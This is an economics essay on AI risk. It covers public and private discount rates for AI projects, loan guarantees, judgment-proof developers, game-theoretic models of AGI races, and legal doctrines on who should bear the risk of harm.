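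There is a good argument against paying extra to prevent deaths that happen together. If a government spends $20 million per life saved on preventing disasters and $10 million on preventing ordinary accidents, it could save more lives by moving money to accidents. Large disasters can do further damage, such as destroying hospitals and governments, and extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. But a government can count those losses directly without treating each death as worse because others died too.

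### When nobody survives to pay

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no court to award damages, no shareholders, insurers, lenders or taxpayers to bear the cost, and no victims to compensate. The developer's owners would die too, but their deaths would be a tiny part of the harm they had risked.

Financial markets don't solve this problem, because a payment is worthless if nobody is alive to receive it. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models investors who buy AI shares as protection against a sudden leap in AI that would leave them worse off. If the annual chance of such a leap is 0.1 percent, raising the chance that it causes extinction from zero to 20 percent lowers the model's price for AI shares only from 10.4 to 10.2 times dividends. That fall reflects lost payouts to investors, not the value of the lives at risk.

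Families can't hedge against extinction either. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, point out that parents who care about their children can partly offset their own mortality, because the children live on. Extinction would remove that offset because the children would die too. In their model, a higher risk of extinction also makes people more impatient, since the future they would be saving for may never come, and this weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it.

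People can therefore bear a risk of extinction only beforehand, by living with the danger, and any compensation would have to come then too. Whether compensation could replace their consent is a separate question. Paying 250 million Americans $100,000 each for a 1 percent risk would cost $25 trillion, about 14 times Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading.

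## Public and private discount rates for AI

Most AI projects cost money now and bring benefits or harm years later. Economists compare present and future effects using a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future gains and losses to present value. At 5 percent, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today, and at 1 percent it is worth about $91. A government with a low rate may therefore want to build a data center that no private investor would fund, even if both expect the same results.

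A discount rate combines a payment for waiting with a payment for risk. Britain's Treasury commissioned a review of its own rate from two economists. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, built up the payment for waiting from three estimates:

- People are slightly impatient, which adds 0.5 percentage points.
- They expect to be richer later, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Consumption per person should grow by about 1.5 percent a year, and each 1 percent of growth lowers the value of an extra pound by about 1.25 percent. This adds 1.875 points.
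- A rare economic disaster might make them much poorer, which is a reason to save. This subtracts 0.5 points.

The total is 1.875 percent above inflation. Freeman and Groom settled on 2 percent after comparing that total with bond yields, a survey and other countries' rates.

Economists agree much less about the payment for risk. *A Simple GDP-based Model for Public Investments at Risk* (Lapeyre and Quinet, 2017) derives it from the same formula as the cost of systematic risk. With the inputs used earlier for a public road, the formula implies that a project with a beta of 1 should earn only about 0.3 percentage points a year for its risk. Yet investors expect British shares to earn about 5 points more than safe assets. Economists call this gap the equity premium puzzle and have at least ten competing explanations for it.

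### The dispute over public projects

Hirshleifer argued that a public project should earn as much as a private one of similar risk, because the money could have been invested privately instead. Suppose a government builds a data center with an expected return of 4 percent, using money that investors would otherwise have put into equally risky projects with an expected return of 7 percent. The country gives up an expected 3 percent a year, however cheaply the government borrowed. Sandmo agreed, and thought that every type of public investment had a private industry with highly correlated returns. For a public data center, that industry would be private data centers.

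Samuelson, Vickrey, Arrow and Lind all favored the riskless rate, but they and Hirshleifer partly agreed. Ahsan and Tsigaris explain that investors in perfect markets would also accept the riskless rate on a project unrelated to their other investments. Hirshleifer's rule and Arrow and Lind's therefore give the same answer when beta is zero. When beta is high, Arrow and Lind's condition of independence fails. The two sides still disagree about whether real markets charge more for systematic risk than it costs taxpayers to bear it.

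Ahsan and Tsigaris used American budget data from 1950 to 2000 to estimate the risk premium on public investment. They treated tax revenue as the government's return and found that its risk premium was small compared with the stock market's, so using the riskless rate would be only a minor error. This is plausible for schools and roads, which raise many kinds of income a little. It is weak support for discounting AI projects at the riskless rate, because an average over all tax revenue is a poor guide to the risk of a project with an unusually high beta.

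Freeman and Groom concluded that the British government is not diversified enough for Arrow and Lind's theorem to apply. Their wording fits Samuelson's argument about pooling risk better than Arrow and Lind's argument about spreading it. But neither pooling nor spreading removes systematic risk, so Freeman and Groom's conclusion still holds.

### What cheap public borrowing hides

Governments can usually borrow more cheaply than AI companies because taxpayers will repay lenders even if the project fails. Public funding therefore looks cheaper than it is, since the interest rate leaves out the risk that taxpayers bear. Similarly, a household that mortgages its home to buy AI shares pays a low interest rate but still bears the risk of the shares.

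The economist Mark Pauly made this argument in 1970, writing that the cost of public investment includes "the assumption of social risk by risk-averting taxpayers" (quoted in Ahsan and Tsigaris). Coleman Bazelon and Kent Smetters in 1999, and Deborah Lucas in 2014, developed the argument into a case against treating the government's borrowing rate as the cost of a risky project. Taxpayers are in much the same position as shareholders, since they receive or pay whatever is left after the government repays its lenders.

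Loan guarantees hide the risk especially well because the government may spend nothing at first. Suppose an AI company borrows $10 billion for a year to build a data center. Lenders charge it 9 percent, while the government pays 4 percent. The company has a 5 percent chance of defaulting and leaving $6 billion unpaid, so the expected loss is $300 million. If the government guarantees the loan, the company can borrow at 4 percent and save $500 million. Taxpayers take on the $300 million expected loss and the risk for which lenders were charging another $200 million.

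If the government charges the company a $300 million fee, the guarantee appears to break even, but taxpayers could still be worse off, depending on when defaults happen. Suppose 250 million taxpayers share any loss equally, so a default costs each of them $24, and their relative risk aversion is 2.

| When the company might default | Cost of risk to taxpayers, beyond the expected loss |
|---|---|
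| In any year, regardless of the economy | $0.14 million |
| Only in bad years, when incomes are $48,000 instead of $52,000 | $24 million |
| Only in bad years, when incomes are $40,000 instead of $60,000 | $115 million |

Lucas's side is right that the guarantee has a hidden cost, but the market price may be higher than that cost. Lenders may charge partly for holding a large, concentrated stake, and spreading the loan among taxpayers would remove that part of the cost. This conclusion depends on how much people dislike risk. With a relative risk aversion of 7, the cost in the last row rises to about $267 million, more than the lenders charged. A data center is most likely to default during an AI slump, so the first row is probably the least realistic.

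### The rates governments use

France comes closest to what the theory recommends. According to Gollier, French evaluators must estimate each project's beta and use this formula:

discount rate = 1.2% + 2% × beta

Suppose three AI projects each have an expected benefit of $100 in ten years:

- New computing capacity has a beta of 2, so its rate is 5.2 percent. The benefit is worth 100 / 1.052¹⁰, or $60.
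- A project unrelated to the economy has a beta of 0 and a rate of 1.2 percent, so its benefit is worth $89.
- Safety work that pays off in bad years has a beta of −0.5 and a rate of 0.2 percent, so its benefit is worth $98.

The $38 gap in value between the computing capacity and the safety work comes entirely from the 2 percentage points that France adds to the discount rate for each unit of beta. If France added the 0.3 points from the simple theory instead, the two benefits would be worth $83 and $90.

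A beta of 2 is an assumption, though some evidence supports it. Gollier estimated betas of 2.10 for software, 1.00 for computers and 0.64 for utilities from share returns between 1930 and 2018. A data center has something in common with all three. Officials using the French formula would value the center's $100 benefit at $59 if they treated it as software, $73 as computers and $78 as a utility. Shares are also riskier than the underlying business when a company has debt. If safe debt provides half of a company's funding, its assets have half the beta of its shares, and a government should compare its own project with the assets.

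From 1997 to 2012, Norway used a similar system, discounting large public projects at between 3.5 and 8 percent depending on their beta. An official report then warned that evaluators had too much discretion and could choose assumptions that favored interested parties. It recommended 4 percent for every project, made up of 2.5 percent for waiting and 1.5 percent for average risk. Norway still uses that rate for the first 40 years of a project.

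The Netherlands uses three discount rates. Under its 2020 rules, the lowest applied to fixed costs, and the highest to benefits that rise or fall sharply with usage when usage depends on the economy. Freeman and Groom list the current rates as 2.2, 2.8 and 4.2 percent. Using separate rates can greatly change the estimated value of a data center with high fixed costs. Suppose a data center is expected to have revenue of $110 billion and fixed costs of $100 billion ten years from now. At the central rate, the $10 billion difference is worth $7.6 billion today. If the revenue qualifies for the highest rate and the costs for the lowest, the data center is worth minus $7.5 billion.

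Britain's public discount rate was 3.5 percent from 2003. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), published on October 28, cut it to 3 percent following a review by Freeman and Groom, who had recommended 2 percent for waiting plus 1 percent for the risk of an average project. They also proposed 1.5 percent for projects that protect society in its worst years, such as pandemic preparation. Defenses against AI-assisted attacks on power grids might qualify for this lower rate, at which a $100 benefit in ten years would be worth $86 today instead of $74. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026).

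American practice has changed twice in three years. From 2003, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and regulation, told agencies to assess regulations at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate came from government bond yields and the higher one from the average pre-tax return on private capital. In 2023, OMB replaced both with a single rate of 2 percent. For public investment, OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023) added a risk premium of 1.1 points, for a total of 3.1 percent. Agencies could instead subtract the cost of risk from each benefit and discount the remainder at 2 percent.

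The second Trump administration withdrew both sets of rules. OMB restored the 2003 rules for regulation in February 2025 (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*). Two months later, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 rules for public investment, which set a rate of 7 percent. OMB (2026) has since issued new rates for leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness studies, but they don't apply to benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

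| Rule in force | Rate | Computing capacity: $100 in ten years | Safety work: $100 in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.2% + 2% × beta | $60 | $98 |
| Netherlands | 2.8%, or 4.2% for some benefits | $66 to $76 | $76 |
| Norway | 4% | $68 | $68 |
| Britain | 3% | $74 | $74 |
| US, public investment | 7% | $51 | $51 |
| US, regulation | 3% and 7% | $51 to $74 | $51 to $74 |

Compared with the French formula, Britain's 3 percent rate overvalues the computing capacity by about a quarter and undervalues the safety work by about a quarter. The American rate for public investment, 7 percent, undervalues the capacity by about a sixth and the safety work by almost half. The American approach resembles Hirshleifer's rule, but it doesn't require the private projects used for comparison to be of similar risk. A government that uses 7 percent because AI is risky will mostly discourage the projects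 that reduce that risk.

### What a single rate costs, and who estimates beta

Gollier's estimate that using a single discount rate costs 15 to 45 percent of consumption comes from a model in which people choose among many projects with different expected returns and betas. He set the inputs to match historical growth, interest rates and risk premiums, including a 1.7 percent chance each year of an economic catastrophe. In the model, people do best by funding only projects whose expected return exceeds 0.86 percent plus 2.22 percent times the project's beta. A project expected to earn 4 percent should go ahead if its beta is 1, where the threshold is 3.08 percent, but not if its beta is 2, where the threshold is 5.3 percent.

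Gollier then examined three mistakes:

- One investor uses 3.08 percent for everything while everyone else adjusts for risk. This investor's loss is equivalent to 27 percent of their wealth.
- Everyone uses a single rate of about 3.06 percent, the average cost of capital in that economy. The loss is equivalent to a permanent 15 percent cut in consumption.
- Everyone uses the riskless rate. So many projects then qualify that people can't afford them all. If they fund a random 60 percent of those that qualify, the loss is 45 percent.

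In the second case, the economy grows faster, at 2 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent. People are still worse off because they have funded too many projects that fail in bad times and too few that help.

The loss depends on how much projects' betas differ. When Gollier doubled the spread of betas, the lone investor's loss rose from 27 to 50 percent. Other changes to the inputs gave losses of between 9 and 25 percent. These figures compare using a single discount rate with knowing every project's beta perfectly, which no government does.

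The Norwegian objection is that officials will choose the beta that gives them the answer they want. Suppose a ministry wants to spend $70 on computing capacity that should bring $100 in benefits in ten years. With a beta of 2, the benefits are worth $60 today, and the ministry should drop the plan. If it claims a beta of 0.5, they are worth $80 and the plan passes. Officials have wide latitude to do this with AI because a new kind of project has no record that an auditor could check the claim against. Even for familiar projects, Freeman and Groom found little good evidence on public-sector betas in Britain. They recommended project-specific rates only where the Treasury is convinced the evidence supports them.

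But lobbying doesn't stop when a government adopts a single rate. Gollier has heard of French industries with high betas pressing for a return to a single rate, which would make their projects look better. He also points out that when American rules offered both 3 and 7 percent, the Trump administration chose 7 percent for carbon emissions, which greatly reduced their official cost. For AI, a finance ministry could reasonably set a few broad bands, as the Dutch have, and decide itself which band computing capacity or safety work belongs in. This would lose some accuracy, but a ministry that wants a data center would no longer choose its own rate.

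### High private rates and harm to outsiders

A private developer may use a higher discount rate than a government because its investors want a higher return for bearing systematic risk, or because they hold large stakes whose risk they can't spread. The developer may also ignore harm to people who neither built nor bought its product. The higher discount rate can reduce investment in AI, while ignoring the harm can increase it, although critics of private AI development sometimes treat both as short-sightedness.

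Suppose a developer can spend $50 now on a model that should earn $100 in ten years and do $80 of harm to outsiders in the same year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the earnings are worth $39 today, so the developer abandons the model. At 5.2 percent, they are worth $60, so it goes ahead. The developer ignores the harm in both cases. If the harm is unrelated to how the economy performs, its present value at the French riskless rate is $71, and the model leaves society $61 worse off. Cheaper capital would therefore lead this developer to give more weight to its future profits, and so to build a model that does others more harm than it earns.

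A developer's discount rate affects how it treats outsiders if a court will make it pay for harming them. At 10 percent, an $80 damages bill due in ten years counts as only $31 today. The higher a company's discount rate, the less it is deterred by liability for harm far in the future.

Governments can make a different mistake by discounting harm more heavily because it is uncertain. A high beta justifies a higher rate for a benefit, since the benefit arrives when people need it least. A harm that strikes when people are already poor hurts them more than the same harm at other times, so it needs a lower rate. Under the French formula, $100 of expected harm in ten years counts as $98 today if its beta is −0.5. An official who applied the computing industry's beta of 2 would count it as $60 and understate the AI project's risk.

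### When there may be no future to wait for

A chance of human extinction raises the riskless discount rate, because people may not be alive to enjoy a future benefit. If the chance is 1 percent a year, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving ten years. At the French rate, a riskless $100 due in ten years is then worth $80 today instead of $89. For small risks, each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one percentage point to the discount rate.

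Growiec and Prettner point out that extinction would kill children as well as their parents, and the same reasoning applies to governments. A citizen's mortality is a poor reason for a government to discount future benefits, because other citizens will still receive them, and Freeman and Groom recommend leaving individual mortality out of the public discount rate. Extinction would leave no one to benefit, so a government has no advantage over a private investor in waiting for benefits that depend on humanity's survival.

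Britain's old 3.5 percent discount rate included one percentage point for catastrophes, which covered existential risk, individual mortality and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. Freeman and Groom kept the point but redefined it as payment for systematic risk, and allowed for economic disasters separately by lowering the riskless rate. People have reason to save more for a disaster they expect to survive, but less if nobody will be left to use the savings, so the two kinds of catastrophe have opposite effects on the discount rate.

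Treating extinction as a fixed addition to the discount rate would be a serious mistake when assessing safety research. Suppose a research program would permanently halve a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, raising humanity's chance of surviving a century from 37 to 61 percent. An official who discounted the program's benefits using the old 1 percent risk would undervalue them, because the program reduces that risk. It is better to estimate the chance of survival with and without the program, include both in the expected benefits, and leave extinction out of the discount rate to avoid counting it twice.

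That approach still requires probabilities. In the technical annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom list catastrophic AI disruption among the cases where nobody may be able to assign meaningful probabilities, and without them discounting can't help. They also advise against using a standard rate for projects large enough to change the growth of the whole economy. Under their formula, if AI raised consumption growth to 10 percent a year, the riskless rate would be 12.5 percent, and $100 due in ten years would be worth $31 today. If AI made consumption shrink by 2 percent a year, the rate would be −2.5 percent, and the same $100 would be worth $129. A government considering a project that could lead to either future has to value each one separately, because no single discount rate is right for both.

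## Limited liability and competition: why developers may accept too much risk

Arrow and Lind thought private investors with large stakes were too cautious. This reasoning assumes investors would bear the whole loss if the project failed. When a project endangers outsiders, its owners bear only part of the loss, so they may accept too much risk.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a model. If it does, the company has a 99 percent chance of gaining $100 billion, and the model has a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. The owners can lose only what the company is worth, so they count the harm as a $1 trillion loss.

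| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $99 billion | $10 billion | +$89 billion |
| Society | $99 billion | $200 billion | −$101 billion |

A risk-neutral company would release the model, and society should want it not to.

### Harm a company can't pay for

Economists call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages a court would award and so isn't deterred by them. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses. He showed that a shortage of assets distorts decisions about whether to do something dangerous and how carefully to do it.

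In the AI example, the release benefits society only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.5 percent, but the company would go ahead at any chance below about 9 percent. It would make the same choice even if the harm were $200 trillion, because its owners can't lose more than $1 trillion.

The company also has too little reason to be careful. If extra testing would halve the chance of disaster, it would be worth about $100 billion to society but only $5.5 billion to the company. If the testing cost $8 billion, the company would skip it.

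That result assumes strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which excuses a company that was careful enough. If the testing counted as reasonable care, the company would do it, because spending $8 billion would spare it an expected loss of $10 billion. But it would then release the model, and society's expected loss would still be $8.5 billion.

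The company would not choose to insure itself fully either, because a fair premium would be $200 billion, and $190 billion of that would pay for harm that the owners would never have borne.

Small companies can be judgment-proof too. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case, because many providers are young companies with little money. Many also limit their liability in their terms of service. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that judgment-proof companies do accept too much risk. The evidence for frontier AI developers is necessarily weaker, since none is known to have caused harm close to the company's own value.

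Shareholders' dislike of risk could restrain a company, but less so when many people own its shares. Suppose 100 million people with the $50,000 household's income and attitude to risk own the developer equally. Each has a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000, and their total cost of risk is about $3 billion, far below the expected gain of $89 billion. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company might refuse the same gamble. Dispersed ownership lowers the cost of bearing financial risk, as Arrow and Lind argued, but here it also removes some caution that incidentally protected outsiders.

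### When a catastrophe would hit every competitor

A company should at least fear a disaster that would destroy it. Competition can remove even this fear. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two risk-neutral players, most naturally countries, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower:

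leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower's payoff = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Here *V* is the value of AGI, *I* is the cost of deploying it and *S* is the follower's share of the value. *π* is the probability that the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. If it isn't aligned, each player suffers a catastrophic loss of *D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)*πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

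Suppose AGI is worth $4 trillion, costs $1 trillion and has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, and the follower gets nothing.

| | Catastrophe costs each player $50 trillion | Catastrophe costs each player $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected payoff | −$2.4 trillion | −$7.4 trillion |
| Follower's expected payoff | −$5 trillion | −$10 trillion |
| Advantage of deploying first | $2.6 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
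| Value of AGI above which players race | $1.1 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| Value above which the leader expects to gain | $6.7 trillion | $12.2 trillion |
| Value above which the two together expect to gain | $12.2 trillion | $23.3 trillion |

Both players would rather deploy than wait, even though the leader expects to lose money. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region." In the first column it runs from $1.1 trillion to $6.7 trillion, and a worse catastrophe widens it. Tan infers that a limited disaster, or "warning shot," would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

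This is slightly overstated, because a warning shot could also change the players' estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and that effect doesn't cancel out completely. If they came to believe that AGI had a 50 percent chance of being aligned, they would race only for a prize of more than $2 trillion.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower got 40 percent of the value, the players would race only for a prize above $5.6 trillion, so $4 trillion would not be enough. If they split the value equally, no prize would be large enough to make them race. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize, and also recommends making developers post capital before they deploy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of such a race could completely dominate the losers.

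Tan also assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't attack may preserve the peace, and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. A developer with a secure lead differs from Tan's players too. Gan cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing. Tan accepts that a leader who could verify such a gap would have time for safety work, but expects a sprint once the follower gets close.

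Another assumption is that both players' systems are equally safe. If one player believes that its own AGI has a 90 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 85 percent, the size of the catastrophe matters again, but a larger one makes that player more eager to deploy rather than more cautious. At a cost of $50 trillion, it would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing, to stop its rival from doing so. Tan points out that the heads of several AI companies have justified competing on similar grounds, though they can't all be right about being the safest. A player that thought its rival's system was 5 percentage points safer would wait if the catastrophe cost $100 trillion.

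For companies, the model fits extinction better than it fits a survivable accident. After a survivable accident, the developer responsible may face lawsuits and lose customers while its competitors carry on. Most of that cost falls on the leader alone, so it doesn't cancel out.

### If both sides can hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result by leaving the rival's decision open. In its model, two countries each choose between a steady pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. A country that stays steady while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability *x*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c*.

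Suppose the first country gets $10 trillion, the second gets $2 trillion and *x* is 25 percent. If both stay steady, each has an even chance of winning and expects $6 trillion. A country that accelerates alone expects $8 trillion minus *c*. The general condition for accelerating against a steady rival is:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If the expected cost is $1 trillion, each country gains by accelerating regardless of what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up worse off than if both had held back. If the cost is $3 trillion, neither wants to accelerate as long as it trusts the other not to, so a larger danger can stop a race.

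But if the rival is already accelerating, both countries will bear the cost anyway, and joining in is worth $2 trillion at any level of danger. Both models give this result. Tan argues that the AGI race is already under way, while Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before it starts. They also stress that holding back works only if each country can check what the other is doing.

Their model gives some reason to reach an agreement early. In a version with many rounds, countries also earn returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Suppose the expected cost is $1 trillion and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. Holding back is stable if steady development earns at least $110 billion more per round than accelerating against a steady rival would. If the chance of AGI arriving is 50 percent, the difference has to be at least $1 trillion.

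*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, also starts from the observation that nothing happens if neither side builds the technology. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a mutual pause is stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be.

According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that two firms may race forever when the risk is low, but will not when it is high. Firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

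### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Developers also decide how much to spend on making a model safe before deployment. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

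When the same resources are divided among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for each firm, but they still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

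Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. If there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above a critical number of firms, more resources increase the danger. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms.

A firm can sometimes help itself by credibly committing to go slowly, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest that AI companies that are investing heavily might still ask for regulation because common rules would let each of them spend more on safety without falling behind.

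Risk doesn't always rise with the number of competitors, however. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, a single developer is safest and two rivals are usually the most reckless. Developers in that model choose how tightly to restrict their technology, and the only drawback of tighter restrictions is a weaker competitive position. With more rivals, loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to decide who wins. In the formula for a developer's incentive to take more risk, the term (*N* − 1)/*N*² falls from 0.25 with two developers to 0.09 with ten.

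In these models, rivalry is therefore more dangerous than a single developer, but the models differ on whether a third or fourth competitor increases the danger. The answer depends partly on whether safety mainly uses money and computing power or mainly makes the product less capable. In AI it does both to some extent, and none of these models measures how real developers behave.

### What holds developers back

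The need to protect its reputation can also make a developer more careful. Customers may leave after an accident that no court would punish, and the most cautious ones, such as banks and hospitals, may never sign up. But the company's value already includes its reputation, so the owners in the $1 trillion example would still lose no more than $1 trillion if every customer left.

Reputation is probably more useful against frequent, visible failures than against a rare disaster. Abraham and colleagues suggest that small accidents caused by haste could provoke a public backlash and slow development. If so, accelerating might not improve a country's chance of winning. But an industry's reputation is partly shared, so careful companies may face some of the backlash caused by a careless competitor.

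The people who build AI have their own lives to protect. If the $1 trillion developer had 10,000 employees and the disaster would kill them all, a 1 percent chance of it would mean 100 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, that adds $1 billion to the company's expected loss, far too little to change its decision. Self-preservation could still have a larger effect, because employees can refuse to take part. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the frontier*, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites.

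Resignations are a weaker restraint. Tan notes that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future AGI, after the team's two leaders left in 2024. When the most worried people leave, those who remain may be more willing to take risks. And employees who believe a competitor would build the same system anyway won't expect to be much safer if they refuse to build it.

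Polborn describes an earlier case in which scientists risked their own lives along with everyone else's. Before the first nuclear test, some Manhattan Project physicists feared that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was above about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the project continued. Fear of death made the scientists check the risk, but it couldn't make their estimate reliable. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the real danger was that the physicists were using the wrong model. A later hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated.

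Developers also have reason to be careful because a serious accident could bring strict new rules. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, setting out how they would manage the risks of more capable models. But most risk management is still voluntary, so a company under pressure from a rival can usually weaken its own policy. If a company caused an accident, the new rules would also bind its competitors, so it might bear only a small part of the rules' cost.

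### Benefits that developers don't capture

Developers can also invest too little in AI, even when they aren't worried about risk, because customers often get more value from a product than they pay for and competitors copy good ideas. Suppose a medical model would cost $60 billion to develop and bring society $100 billion in benefits, but the developer could earn only $40 billion from it. No developer would build it, and society would miss out on a net gain of $40 billion.

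The same gap could make the $1 trillion company's release worthwhile for society. The earlier figures assumed that the company captured all the benefits. If a successful release would also bring customers and imitators more than about $102 billion, the release would have a positive expected value for society, and the company would be right to go ahead. Even then, the company would be wrong to skip $8 billion of testing that was worth $100 billion to society.

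Racing complicates the case for more investment, because a developer may gain far more from being first than society does. If AGI worth $4 trillion arrives a month earlier, society gains about $16 billion at a 5 percent discount rate. But the developer that wins by a month may get most of the $4 trillion, largely at its rival's expense. Companies can therefore spend too much on reaching a milestone first and too little on useful products that others could easily copy.

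Easy copying also makes racing less attractive. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a lagging developer might benefit from the leader's work, which would change their results. If the second country in the earlier example got $8 trillion instead of $2 trillion, a country that accelerated against a steady rival would gain only $0.5 trillion before counting the danger. Holding back would then be stable if the expected cost of the danger were above $0.5 trillion, down from $2 trillion. But developers have less reason to do pioneering work if they expect others to copy it.

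The same problem affects safety research. A developer that finds a cheaper way to detect dangerous behavior in models could protect many people by publishing it, including those its competitors put at risk, but it would earn little by doing so. Public funding for such research would help make up for this weak incentive without making a dangerous release more profitable. A general subsidy for AI development would pay for useful products, but it would also fund the race between developers.

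## Tests for placing a risk: prevention, spreading, benefit and consent

Public money can make AI safer or pay for a race between developers, so anyone who proposes sharing AI's risks with the public needs to explain what the sharing is for. Geistfeld's *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts* quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1961 complaint that "to say 'risk distribution' is really to say very little." The phrase can refer to how the law affects people's use of resources (including their efforts to prevent harm), to spreading losses across society, or to dividing gains and losses fairly.

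Society could place a risk on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whoever can bear it most cheaply, or whoever gains from the activity. Moral philosophers add a fourth test, which is whether the people in danger have consented to the risk, directly or through a fair procedure. Arrow and Lind's theorem helps only to identify who can bear the risk most cheaply.

### The cheapest preventer

In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, disputes much of the book but endorses its practical advice to find the "cheapest cost avoider" and make that party legally responsible.

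Suppose a flaw in a coding model will cost the 10,000 firms that use it $20 million in total. The developer could fix it for $2 million, or each firm could catch it with a $1,000 check, for $10 million in total. Both options cost less than the loss, but the developer should bear the loss because it can prevent the harm for a fifth of what the firms would spend. If one firm connects the model to dangerous machinery that the developer knows nothing about, that firm can probably prevent the resulting harm most cheaply.

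Officials often won't know who can prevent a harm most cheaply. Calabresi (2005), in *Neologisms Revisited*, ranks the possible approaches by how much knowledge they require. Prohibiting an activity requires the most, judging whether someone was at fault requires less, and picking the party best placed to decide about safety requires less still. An authority that can't identify that party can put the loss on the "best briber," the party that can most easily find the right decision-maker and pay it to act. A developer that sells access to its model is a good candidate, because it has contracts with its customers and can cut off careless ones. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download gives up most of that control.

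Calabresi points out that ordinary business already works similarly. Someone who opens a shoe business and fails bears the loss, even if they could not have foreseen it. Bankruptcy law leaves part of the loss with lenders, which gives them a reason to warn of trouble early. An AI developer's lenders have the same reason to watch it closely, unless they expect the government to rescue them.

### The cheapest bearer

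Posner and Rosenfield (1977), in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law*, considered who should pay when an unexpected event stops one party to a contract from doing what it promised. They argued that one party may be the "superior risk bearer" because it is better placed to prevent the event or can insure against the loss more cheaply. When neither party can prevent the event, only the cost of insurance matters.

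*In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* (Wagner, 1995) describes such a case. Westinghouse sold a nuclear reactor to a Florida utility and agreed to take away the used fuel, expecting to make $20 million by reprocessing it. A change in federal policy, which neither company could have prevented, ruled out reprocessing and left Westinghouse facing $80 million in storage costs. A court excused it from the contract because the loss was so much larger than the expected profit. The utility may have been able to bear the loss at lower cost, if it could recover the money in small amounts from many customers, but the size of Westinghouse's loss doesn't show that it could.

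Companies seem to find the test hard to use. Benoliel (2020), in *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, examined 1,926 contracts and found that most did not assign such risks to the cheapest bearer. He says this is because the test is expensive to apply and its results are uncertain. Businesses can write a different rule into their contracts, but most people whom AI might harm have no contract with the developer.

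Posner also questions how much it matters who bears a loss. In his view, compensation only moves money, so leaving a victim uncompensated is not itself a cost to society. The real cost, to him, is what people pay insurers above their expected losses. This is a fair point about victims who can buy insurance, but those who can't must bear the whole cost of risk. For the household facing a 1 percent chance of losing 90 percent of its income, that cost was about eight times the expected loss.

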